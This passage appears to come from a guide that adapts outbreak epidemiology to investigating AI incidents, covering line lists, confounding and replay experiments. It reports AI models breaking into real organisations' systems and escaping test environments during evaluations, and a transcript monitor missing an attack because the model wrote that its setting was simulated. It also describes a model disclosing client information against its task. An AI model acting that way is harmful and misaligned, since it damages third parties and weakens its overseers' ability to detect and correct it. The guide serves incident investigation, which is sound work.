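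Each case gets a row in the line list, with its time, amount, grade, model version, prompt version, documents and tools. A column for how staff found the case is also useful, because a pattern that appears only among complaints may reflect who complains. CDC's rule for collecting such details is "Get it while you can", which is especially relevant to transcripts that expire.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

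Anthropic's search of its own records in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to find every case, even with excellent access to the evidence. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began checking two days later whether its Claude models had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day had identified three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-in.

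Those three incidents comprised six runs, because four of the runs had attacked the same organisation. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure are one incident or several. An investigator can avoid the problem by counting both incidents and runs and labelling each count.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent to carry out the search, to save time, and that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident among them. It dated from January, although the July report had put the earliest incidents in April.

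A better reviewer would not have helped, because the reviewer never received those transcripts. A sensible precaution is to list every run from an independent source, such as billing records, and check the list against the transcripts before searching. The same caution applies to searches that find nothing. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but how reassuring that is depends on how complete the scan was.

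Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents, now comprising seven runs, and no others as severe or worse. Milder cases may still exist, because the severity threshold in effect limits what counts as a case.

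The two searches also show how much the measured rate depends on the denominator. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. Claude behaved the same way in both searches, but most of the transcripts in the larger one came from work that gave it little opportunity to attack anyone. The lower rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger of a security test with an open connection.

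### What two-stage screening can miss

Only seven of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts were known cases, or about 1 in 1.3 million, so a flag from the first stage was almost no evidence of an attack. The first stage was useful because it quickly removed 98% of all transcripts, leaving fewer for the slower reviewer to read.

The second stage then has to be extremely accurate. If Claude had wrongly escalated one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms to find seven real cases. At one in 100,000, they would have had 92 to read, which a small team could manage. But a reviewer strict enough to achieve that may also dismiss real cases. Misses also accumulate across the stages, because the second stage can't recover cases the first has discarded. If each stage catches 90% of the cases that reach it, the two together catch 81%.

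The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than the others, since an earlier search had already found three of them.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would hardly help with something this rare, though random sampling works well for the shop, where 3% of refunds are wrong. If staff read 3,000 transcripts and found no cases, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000, so there could still be about 470,000 cases among the 472 million unflagged transcripts. A proposed alternative is to plant many kinds of artificial cases among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds.

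Some of the planted cases should contain misleading reasoning by the model. Anthropic separately tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, but about 50% when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would be a mistake. In another incident, the monitor probably caught the attack only because the model had realised it had done harm and written that down. It is safer for the reviewer to read each flagged transcript with and without the reasoning, and to follow up a warning from either reading.

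## Looking for patterns by time, version and user

Once every case has a row in the line list, the investigator can sort the cases by time, component version and user group. The resulting patterns often suggest which theories to test. These categories are the proposed counterparts of the epidemiologist's time, place and person. Version replaces place because sessions that ran through the same model, prompt, tool or server can share a cause, wherever the users were.

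### Reading a line list and a curve

In a new version of the refund case, the online shop handled 20,000 refund sessions between 1 and 10 June, 2,000 a day, and a search of its payment records found 40 wrong refunds. On 6 June the shop began introducing a new model and a new connector, the code that passes the assistant's refund requests to the payment service. Six rows of the line list might look like this.

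| Started | Due | Paid | Grade | Model | Connector | Customer | Found through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June, 09:12 | $35 | $53 | Confirmed | Old | Old | Regular | Log search |
| 6 June, 14:05 | $40 | $4,000 | Confirmed | New | New | New | Complaint |
| 6 June, 15:31 | $22 | $2,200 | Confirmed | New | New | Regular | Log search |
| 8 June, 11:47 | $90 | $9,000 | Probable | New | New | Regular | Log search |
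| 9 June, 16:20 | $18 | $1,800 | Confirmed | Old | New | New | Log search |
| 10 June, 10:02 | $60 | $75 | Confirmed | New | Old | Regular | Log search |

In these six rows, four refunds were exactly 100 times too large, and all four went through the new connector. The other two were wrong by small amounts, and one of them happened before the release. The shop may therefore have two faults, one older than the other.

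The model column should record the model that did the work, which isn't always the one the user selected. InfoQ (2026) reports complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hands tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than users expect, and that users can see this only in detailed logs.

Epidemiologists plot the cases by time of onset in a chart called an epidemic curve. Each square below is one case.

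| Date | Cases | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 1 | ■ |
| 2 June | 1 | ■ |
| 3 June | 0 | |
| 4 June | 2 | ■■ |
| 5 June | 1 | ■ |
| 6 June | 6 | ■■■■■■ |
| 7 June | 8 | ■■■■■■■■ |
| 8 June | 7 | ■■■■■■■ |
| 9 June | 9 | ■■■■■■■■■ |
| 10 June | 5 | ■■■■■ |

Cases rose from 5 in the first 10,000 sessions to 35 in the next 10,000. The width of the bars can change the pattern, so it's worth drawing the curve with more than one width. In CDC's plots of a salmonella outbreak that followed a church fundraiser in Maryland, daily bars show one peak and six-hour bars show three. A daily chart would likewise hide that a fault appears only during the nightly backup.

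The shape of the curve is another clue. A single contaminated meal typically produces a steep rise and a slower decline, while a source that stays contaminated produces a plateau. An intermittent source produces jagged bars, and spread from person to person should, in theory, produce a series of peaks, each taller than the last. The June curve looks like a plateau, which fits a faulty release that is still live. Jagged bars would fit a bad document that only some sessions load. Growing peaks could appear if an assistant saved a bad note in shared memory and later sessions copied it.

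Epidemiologists count back from the cases by the illness's incubation period, about a month for hepatitis A, to find the likely date of exposure. A faulty connector can do harm in the first session that uses it, so the shop should first look for changes made on the day the curve rises. Some faults take longer to appear, such as those that occur only in sessions left open for hours.

The CDC recommends examining any case that stands apart from the rest. When a picnic causes food poisoning, a very early case may be the cook, who tasted the dish hours before the guests. At a software company, it may be an employee who received part of the release a day before everyone else, which narrows down which part is at fault.

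Cases should be compared as rates here too, because one version may handle more traffic than another. In CDC's example of ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks, Chippewa County in Wisconsin had 17 cases and Rusk County had 9, but Rusk had the higher rate because its population is much smaller. Similarly, a server type with few cases may have the highest rate if it handles little traffic.

### The pattern each cause predicts

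Each of the seven candidate causes should produce its own pattern in the line list. The predictions below are a proposed adaptation of outbreak practice, and the last column describes how each one can fail.

| Candidate cause | Pattern it predicts | How the pattern can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cases across all products using one model version, starting when each product adopts it | Companies often change the prompt and code on the same day |
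| Prompt | A step at the prompt change, in one product only | The wording may harm one model and not another, so it looks like a model fault |
| Injected text | Cases wherever the assistant read one document, page or sender's email | The document may only mark a difficult kind of task, or the attacker may vary the text |
| Training data | Cases around one topic, phrase or style, continuing in later models trained on the same material | A product setting may bring the behaviour out, so it looks like a prompt fault |
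| Tool | Cases in sessions that called one tool, whatever the model | Harder tasks call more tools, and the tool's owner may not announce changes |
| Scaffolding | Cases in one application, while the same model works well elsewhere | The bug may need a rare condition, so the average hardly moves |
| Serving infrastructure | Cases on one server type or platform, often intermittent | Routing may keep some users on bad servers, so it looks like a difference between users |

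### Three serving bugs at once

These patterns are easiest to see when one component fails at a time. In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure overlapped. Users complained that Claude's answers had become worse but disagreed about how and when. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) is the company's account of the episode and distinguishes the three faults.

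The earliest fault began on 5 August, when a routing error started sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load between servers, and the affected share rose to a peak of 16% two days later.

On 25 August, a misconfiguration began corrupting output on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

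The third bug was in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for those chips. New code for choosing the next word triggered the bug, which sometimes excluded the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until 26 August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests too. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour could change when engineers switched on debugging tools.

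Negative reports jumped on 29 August, when a load-balancing change spread a fault that was already 24 days old. A single curve of complaints would therefore have dated the fault to the wrong day. Anthropic didn't connect the jump to the change at first, because it had no clear way to link complaints posted online with recent changes to its infrastructure.

Sorting by user would also have been confusing, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One user might therefore have had many bad responses in one afternoon while a colleague doing the same work noticed no problem. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.

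Sorting by platform looks more useful in hindsight, because a defect in Sonnet 4's weights would have appeared on every platform. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The output corruption and compiler bug affected neither service.

A narrower case definition would also have helped. "An English answer containing stray Thai or Chinese characters" would have picked out mainly the output corruption, whereas "a worse answer than usual" mixed all three bugs together. But somebody has to read the bad answers to write a narrower definition, and Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. Anthropic's standard tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers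 from an isolated mistake.

In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had found and resolved two issues. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of them, and its full account of 17 September described three bugs. An investigator who finds a real bug should check whether it could explain every case before ending the search. For example, a routing error confined to Sonnet 4 could not have explained bad answers from Haiku.

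### How a healthy API narrowed the search

Complaints rose again in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) quotes a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

One comparison removed a large part of the search. Other companies' software reaches the same Claude models through Anthropic's API, a programming interface, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company could immediately confirm that the API and the servers behind it were unaffected. Faulty weights or servers should have harmed API customers too. That left the prompts, settings and scaffolding of Claude Code and two related products, where the company eventually found three separate changes:

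- On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The code should have done this once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it did so at every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
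- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Together with other prompt changes, this made the code worse. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

According to these dates, none of the three faults was active between 10 and 16 April. A graph of complaints would probably have blurred that gap, because people complain late. Running the same coding tasks on the public version every day might have shown the gap, if some of the tasks included an hour's pause.

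The idle-session bug would have made the assistant forgetful only for users who left a session idle for long enough, such as a programmer who took a long lunch. An investigator could have found this pattern only with a line-list column for the longest pause in each session. Anthropic believes the bug also caused a seemingly unrelated complaint, that usage limits were running out faster, because the system could no longer reuse stored copies of earlier text.

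Anthropic's staff were a poor comparison group. Many of them used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an internal experiment with message queues made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public build missed it. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

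The prompt change arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so anybody comparing 15 April with 17 April could have blamed either one. Anthropic separated them by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and the new model could not have caused the drop in the older one.

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a wider pattern in which users blame the model for problems often caused by a change in the tools or infrastructure around it. Such a change is a reasonable first guess, but it can also be wrongly blamed when the model is at fault.

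### Comparing exposed and unexposed sessions

An investigator sorts the cases to find possible causes, then tests each one by comparing sessions that had the suspected condition, called the exposure, with sessions that did not. The risk ratio is the rate of cases among the exposed sessions divided by the rate among the unexposed, so a ratio of 1 means the exposure made no visible difference.

CDC illustrates this with an outbreak after a company banquet in Virginia, in which 57 of the 116 guests interviewed became ill. Of the 81 guests who ate the beef, 53 became ill (65%), compared with 4 of the 35 who did not (11%). The risk ratio was 5.7, and beef could account for almost every case. The figures for potatoes show why the unexposed group is necessary. Guests who ate potatoes became ill at about the same rate as those who didn't (49% and 50%), even though about 70% of the sick guests had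 eaten them.

The same calculation shows a large disparity in a case from OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose even more with GPT-5.4. When staff sorted the responses by user setting, they found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

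Given those shares, if 100,000 responses contained 1,000 mentions of goblins, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 667 of them, or 26.7 per 100 responses. The other 97,500 would contain 333, or 0.34 per 100. The Nerdy rate is therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere.

The Nerdy system prompt was an obvious possible cause of the goblin mentions, since it included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. But a third of the mentions came from responses without that prompt. To estimate how much an exposure contributes, CDC uses the share of all cases that would disappear if the exposed group had only the unexposed group's rate. Here that share is about 66%, so even if the Nerdy setting caused all the excess among its own users, switching it off would leave about a third of the mentions.

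OpenAI traced the root cause to a reward, a score that reinforces some answers over others, which it had used in training to teach the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. During training, mentions of these creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy setting but had started training before anyone found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding agent.

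The ratio of 78 correctly showed where the behaviour was concentrated, but a fix based on it alone would have failed. The setting was associated with the goblins partly because both traced back to the same training.

### When two parts change together

The shop's 40 wrong refunds are similarly hard to trace, because the shop introduced the new model and the new connector together. But some sessions got only one of them, and comparing those sessions can help show which change caused the errors.

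| | New connector | Old connector |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 cases in 3,000 sessions (1.0%) | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Old model | 2 in 1,000 (0.2%) | 7 in 15,000 (0.047%) |

Suppose the engineer responsible for the model investigates the connector, and the connector's engineer investigates the model. Each finds strong evidence against the other's work. Sessions with the new connector had 32 cases in 4,000 (0.8%), compared with 8 in 16,000 (0.05%) for the old one, a risk ratio of 16. Sessions with the new model had 31 cases in 4,000 (0.775%), compared with 9 in 16,000 (0.056%) for the old one, a risk ratio of about 14.

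These ratios are crude, meaning that each one ignores everything except one exposure. The new connector was present in 75% of the new model's sessions but 6% of the old model's, so much of the harm that went with the connector also counts against the model, and vice versa. A condition that distorts a comparison in this way is a confounder, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) defines as a factor related to both the exposure and the outcome that does not lie on the causal path between them. IARC warns that ignoring a confounder can reverse the direction of an apparent effect.

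The remedy is to stratify, which means comparing like with like inside each group:

- Among sessions with the new connector, the new model's rate is 1.0% and the old model's is 0.2%, a ratio of 5.
- Among sessions with the old connector, the rates are 0.1% and 0.047%, a ratio of about 2.
- For the connector, the ratio is 10 with the new model and about 4 with the old one.

All four ratios are well below the crude ratios of 14 and 16, which indicates confounding. The ratios for each part also differ between groups, which suggests that the effect of one part depends on the other (interaction). A single average would hide this, so *The Wrecking Ball*, a chapter in a university epidemiology textbook, recommends presenting the results for each group separately.

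The new model alone adds 0.053 percentage points to the baseline rate of 0.047%, and the new connector alone adds 0.153. If these effects simply added up, sessions with both would have a rate of about 0.25%, or 8 cases in 3,000 sessions. The shop had 30, so most of the harm appears only when the new model and new connector are used together.

If the differences are causal, restoring the old connector would cut those 30 cases to about 3, and restoring the old model would cut them to about 6. Either repair would prevent most of the loss, so each engineer was partly right. One possible explanation is that the new connector's documentation doesn't state whether amounts are in dollars or cents, and the new model treats them as cents more often than the old one did. The shop can test this by re-running some of the sessions with one part changed.

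It should also check whether anything else happened on 6 June. Sessions with neither new part had 5 cases in 10,000 before that date and 2 in 5,000 afterwards, so their rate hardly changed. An attack on all customers or a fault in the payment service would probably have raised that rate.

But the shop should not stratify by everything it can measure. If the new model does harm by calling the payment service twice, comparing only sessions with the same number of calls would make it look harmless, because the comparison would remove the difference in calls that caused the loss. This is why IARC's definition excludes factors on the causal path.

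### Small counts and too many columns

The refund table's cell for the new model alone contains only 1 case in 1,000 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.003% to 0.56%. The new model alone might be harmless or roughly 12 times as bad as the old arrangement. The ratios of 2 and 10 are also uncertain because they depend on this cell.

Despite this uncertainty, it is fairly safe to conclude that the connector made a difference. The new model had the new connector in 75% of its sessions, so if the connector made no difference, about 75% of the model's 31 cases should have fallen in those sessions. In fact 30 of the 31 did, and the chance of a split at least that lopsided is about 1 in 660. It is also fairly safe to conclude that the new model and new connector together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Even if the weak cell had 3 cases instead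 of 1, simple addition would predict about 14 cases where the shop had 30.

The data can't support the stronger claim that the combination is worse than the two risk ratios multiplied together. Multiplying them predicts 13 cases with the current numbers, but would predict 39 if the weak cell had held 3.

Chance also produces false suspects when the line list has many columns. An investigator who tests 100 irrelevant exposures, and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, should expect about five false alarms. The investigator can guard against this by looking for suspects in one week's sessions and testing them on another week's. It also helps to check whether the exposure could account for most of the cases, as beef did at the banquet.

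### Sampling when the logs are too large

The shop could fill in its table because its logs record the model and connector for every session. Other exposures, such as whether the assistant saw a particular email, are harder to establish. If staff have to read transcripts to find out, they won't read 20,000 of them.

A case-control study avoids most of the reading. Staff compare how common the exposure was in all 40 cases with how common it was in a random sample of sessions without an error, known as controls. CDC finds that more than four controls per case are rarely worth the effort, so 160 controls would be enough here.

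Among the 40 cases, 32 had the new connector and 8 did not, so the odds were 4 to 1. About a fifth of ordinary sessions had it, so a typical sample of 160 controls would contain 32 with it and 128 without, giving odds of 1 to 4. Dividing 4 by ¼ gives an odds ratio of 16. This is the same as the crude risk ratio, but staff would examine only 200 sessions instead of 20,000. The odds ratio has the same confounding, so they would still have to stratify by model.

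The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when cases are rare. At the banquet, where half the guests fell ill, the odds ratio for beef would be 14.7, although the risk ratio was 5.7. Similarly, if an assistant fails in half its sessions, an odds ratio of 15 doesn't mean that failure is 15 times as likely.

Choosing the controls is the difficult part. They should come from sessions that could have become cases, which for the shop means refund sessions during the same ten days. If staff sampled from all conversations, the controls would include many about late deliveries, which never load a payment connector. Any payment connector would then look dangerous just because refunds require one.

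### The outbreak first blamed on tomatoes

In 2008, American investigators followed this method and still named the wrong food at first. CDC's *Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections Associated with Multiple Raw Produce Items* (2008) describes how they interviewed 19 patients in detail, used the answers to write a questionnaire, and then compared 51 patients with 106 healthy people. Raw tomatoes had been eaten by 88% of the patients and 64% of the healthy people. The odds ratio was 6.7, and 5.6 after adjusting for tortillas. On 7 June the authorities warned the whole country against certain kinds of tomato.

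People kept falling ill. Investigators traced the suspect tomatoes back through their suppliers but found no common farm or distributor. Patients also tended to have eaten Mexican-style food, which was odd if the source was tomatoes, since almost every cuisine uses them.

*National Outbreak of Salmonella Serotype Saintpaul Infections* (Mody, Greene and colleagues, 2011) reports that the breakthrough came from restaurants in Texas. At one restaurant, investigators compared 47 sick customers with 40 healthy ones across 244 menu items and obtained the recipes. The odds ratio for illness was 18 for raw tomatoes and 28 for raw jalapeño peppers. The fresh salsa contained both, so most people who had eaten one had eaten the other. When the investigators put both ingredients into the same statistical model, the odds ratio for jalapeños was 25 and the ratio for tomatoes fell to 1.0.

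That result alone did not rule out the tomatoes. Nearly all the patients had eaten both ingredients, so the plausible range around the 1.0 ran from 0.01 to 81. Customers of a restaurant chain in the same state had also fallen ill after eating salsa, but the chain's recipe used canned tomatoes. Raw jalapeños were the only ingredient the two salsas could have had in common.

The original questionnaire could not have implicated peppers because it didn't ask about them. The investigators left them out because only 5 of the 19 patients in the early interviews had mentioned eating any peppers other than bell peppers. Many people don't notice a chopped ingredient. Mody and colleagues found two patients who had told the national study that they ate no jalapeños at the restaurant, although both had eaten the salsa. Someone investigating an AI incident has an advantage if the logs record every document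 and tool in a session, but would still miss a connector if the line list had no column for it.

Later laboratory tests supported the new explanation, finding the outbreak strain on a jalapeño from a Texas distributor and on serrano peppers from a Mexican farm. *2008 outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul infections associated with raw produce* (2011) reports 1,500 confirmed cases and two deaths. The authorities issued their first national warning about jalapeños on 9 July, more than a month after their national warning about tomatoes. They withdrew the tomato warning on 17 July. According to Progressive Grocer's *Study Vindicates Tomatoes in ’08 Salmonella Outbreak*, Florida's tomato growers suffered the most from the mistake.

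Companies often release a new model, prompt and connector together, and an investigator can't tell which one caused an incident even from thousands of sessions that had all three. The investigator should therefore look early for a customer who received one of them without the others, because a few of that customer's sessions can separate the possible causes.

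## Re-running the incident with one part changed

If no customer ever had the new model with the old connector, the shop can test that combination by replaying a saved session with the old connector swapped in. Two sessions from the logs may differ in ways nobody recorded, but if the replay accurately copies everything except the connector, any difference in the results comes from that change or from chance.

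### The procedure

The techniques below come from AI research, but the sequence is a proposed adaptation for incidents.

1. Choose a case and a starting point. The shop takes the $40 refund of 6 June that became $4,000, and starts just before the assistant's first word. A copy of the payment service records each request without paying anybody.
2. Write one yes-or-no question and use it for every run, such as "Did the payment service receive a request for more than $40?" CHIVE, the prompt-editing pipeline of Karvonen and colleagues, fixes its question before the first edit so that all the rates are comparable.
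3. Re-run the session unchanged and count the failures. This gives the baseline rate.
4. Compare the unchanged runs with the record of the incident. If the order lookup originally returned "40.00", the restored one should too.
5. Replace one component, such as the model, the system prompt, a document or a tool result. Hold everything else fixed and run the session again, at least as many times as the calculations below require.
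6. Make a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a greeting. If the rate moves anyway, the behaviour may be sensitive to almost any edit, and the result of step 5 means little.
7. Repeat the work on other cases, since one session may have a cause of its own.
8. Test combinations of changes.

### Which part to swap first

The best first test is to undo everything the release changed at once. If wrong refunds still occur at the same rate, the release didn't cause them, and the shop doesn't need to test each change separately.

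After that, it makes sense to change text before software, because editing a saved context takes minutes and works even with a rented model. In one session that CHIVE investigated, a model invented a file name for a tool call. The system prompt contained a rule to respond with "NO other text", and without that rule the model pointed out that the file was missing. Text that outsiders could have written is worth testing early, since an attacker may try again. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) describes changing text by the word, the sentence or the entire document. It's usually quicker to start with documents and narrow down.

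Tools and scaffolding come next, since swapping them requires a working copy of the old code. The model can usually wait until last. An older model differs from its successor in many ways, so if it avoids the error, staff still don't know which difference was responsible. The line list can change this order. If cases appeared in every product that adopted one model version, staff should test the model first.

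### How many runs are enough

The same context can lead to a correct refund on one run and a wrong one on the next. Goethals and colleagues point out that this undermines the usual way of explaining an automated decision, which is to look for a change in the input that changes the output. The output might also change when the system is run again on the same input. Investigators therefore have to check whether an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs.

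Suppose the unchanged session goes wrong 13% of the time. If the shop restores the old connector and the change has no effect, each run still has an 87% chance of being clean. The chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is 0.87 to the power *n*, which is 5.4% for 21 runs and 4.7% for 22. So the shop needs 22 clean runs in a row before the probability of getting them by luck falls below the conventional 5% threshold.

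Those 22 runs are evidence that the swap did something, but they don't establish that it cured the fault. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with *n* clean runs, statisticians solve

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

which gives a *p* of about 3/*n* when *n* is large. This is the upper 95% limit. After 22 clean runs the true rate could still be almost 13%, after 100 it could be 3%, and after 300 it could be 1%. A shop that wants to switch refunds back on should care more about this limit than about the 5% threshold.

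The baseline failure rate is uncertain too. If the shop saw 26 failures in 200 unchanged runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 18%. At 9%, the shop would need 32 clean runs to make luck an unlikely explanation.

Detecting a partial improvement takes far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves a 13% rate, the shop would need more than 300 runs of each version. CHIVE can use just 30 runs per edit because it investigates only behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time and looks for large changes.

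A rare fault may not reappear in the first step, when the session is re-run unchanged. If a session goes wrong 1% of the time, there is an 80% chance that 22 unchanged runs will all be clean, so the shop shouldn't conclude from clean runs that the incident was a fluke. It should run the session several hundred times, or try other cases until it finds one that fails more often.

### The refund replays

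The line list suggested that the new model and new connector caused most of their harm when used together. Suppose the shop replays the $40 refund 200 times with each combination of model and connector and gets these results.

| | New connector | Old connector |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 26 wrong in 200 (13%) | 2 in 200 (1%) |
| Old model | 4 in 200 (2%) | 0 in 200 |

The 13% is much higher than the 1% in the logs because the shop chose a session that had already failed, and such sessions tend to be the most prone to failure. The shop can use the 13% to compare the four versions, but not to estimate how often customers receive wrong refunds.

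Restoring the old model cuts the failure rate by 11 points, and restoring the old connector cuts it by 12. These reductions add up to 23 points, although there were only 13 to remove, because most of the failures occur only when the new model and new connector are used together. Restoring either old part prevents those failures, so they are counted in both reductions.

The shop can't conclude that the new model is harmful by itself. Two failures in 200 are too few to distinguish from none in 200, since the old arrangement's failure rate could be as high as 1.5%.

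Replays can also test whether the model is confusing dollars with cents, which the logs could not do. The shop can keep both new parts and add one line to the connector's documentation stating that amounts are in dollars. If 200 runs then produce no errors, the shop can fix the problem without giving up either part.

### When single changes mislead

In the refund case, changing either part alone would have revealed a cause. Aditya and Gerson's experiments on Kimi K2.5 show how changing one part at a time can miss a cause. In the investor-email task, removing the ethically troubling content cut the model's disclosure of the company's surveillance business from 65% of runs to 35%. A simple reading would be that the ethical content accounts for about half of the behaviour.

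Other single changes had smaller effects. When the researchers wrote into the legal review that investors faced no financial risk, the rate fell to 54%. Removing a sentence saying the task was part of an automated workflow lowered it to 51%. Changing the fundraising company's location from Myanmar to Sweden lowered it to 59%, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant.

They then removed the ethical and legal triggers together and varied two remaining factors: the company's country and a sentence noting that investor materials described the client vaguely as "regional security services".

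| Ethical and legal triggers already removed | Sentence about vague materials kept | Sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Myanmar | 18% disclosed | 19% |
| Company in Sweden | 13% | 3% |

The disclosure rate started at 18%. Removing the sentence alone had no effect and changing the country alone had little, so an investigator who stopped there would have dismissed both factors. When the researchers made both changes, disclosure nearly vanished. Either factor alone was enough to keep the model disclosing in some runs, so each one hid the effect of removing the other.

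Adding parts to a clean version shows which causes are sufficient on their own. In the same table, the clean version has a rate of 3%. Putting Myanmar back raises it to 19%, and putting the sentence back raises it to 13%. Causes that are needed together show up when parts are removed from the failing version. In the refund table, removing one new part almost stops the errors, while adding one to the old arrangement raises the rate by only 1 or 2 points.

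A sensible plan is to remove each change on its own from the failing version and add each on its own to the clean version. This is a proposal based on these two patterns, not an established protocol. Seven suspect changes can be combined in 128 ways, but this plan tests only 16 combinations: the failing version, the clean version, seven single removals and seven single additions. The shop could then test pairs of the parts that mattered. The plan would catch both patterns described here, but it could still miss a change that causes the failure only in combination with two specific others.

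The researchers also varied the recipient while keeping the surveillance material the same. The model disclosed it in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter and 11% to landlords. The model was probably mainly warning people who were about to make a financial decision, since a simple objection to surveillance should have produced more similar rates. A test that only removed the surveillance material could not have shown this, because the recipient would have been the same in every run.

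### Replays that don't match the incident

Replays of an incident can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. They restored each state several times and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

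The saved files were identical down to the last character, but they didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy resumed from the same wrong place. When the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched the original. Step 4 of the procedure is meant to catch this kind of fault, which would go unnoticed if replays were compared only with each other.

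It's unclear how much such differences matter for an incident. The final result was the same in all 24 states, and the experiment didn't involve a model whose behaviour might have changed. A shop that compares rates over hundreds of runs needs a similar mix of conditions, but each replay doesn't have to match the original exactly. Exact replay may be impossible anyway when the model runs on its developer's servers.

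Live services cause a bigger problem. A web page may have changed since the incident, and investigators can't ask a customer to repeat the conversation. They can feed the model the recorded tool results, but only until the model does something new. If the assistant originally looked up order 1182 but asks for the customer's address in the replay, there is no recorded answer to give it.

For the refund, the shop can avoid this by stopping each run at the first payment request, which is enough to answer its question. Re-running a longer incident requires a working copy of the service or simulated results, often written by another model. Simulated results may be wrong in ways that affect the behaviour, and the model may detect that they look artificial. Aditya and Gerson checked for this and found nearly the same rates whether or not Kimi had written that it might be in a test.

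Investigators can also create an impossible situation by editing only the history. Suppose the assistant has already refunded $4,000 and investigators delete that step from its context. The payment service still lists the refund, but nothing in the model's context explains who made it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend starting the re-run before the event to measure its full effect, including what it changed in the outside world.

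### Edits that change too much or too little

Deleting a suspicious email from the assistant's context also removes its harmless content, including information the task may need. Goethals and colleagues mostly replace words with underscores instead of deleting them, so the input still shows that something was there. A harmless email of the same length is probably a better substitute for a whole email.

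Even the label on a text can affect how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues (2026), who took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An investigator who moves a sentence from one part of the context to another may therefore also change its apparent source, which can affect the result.

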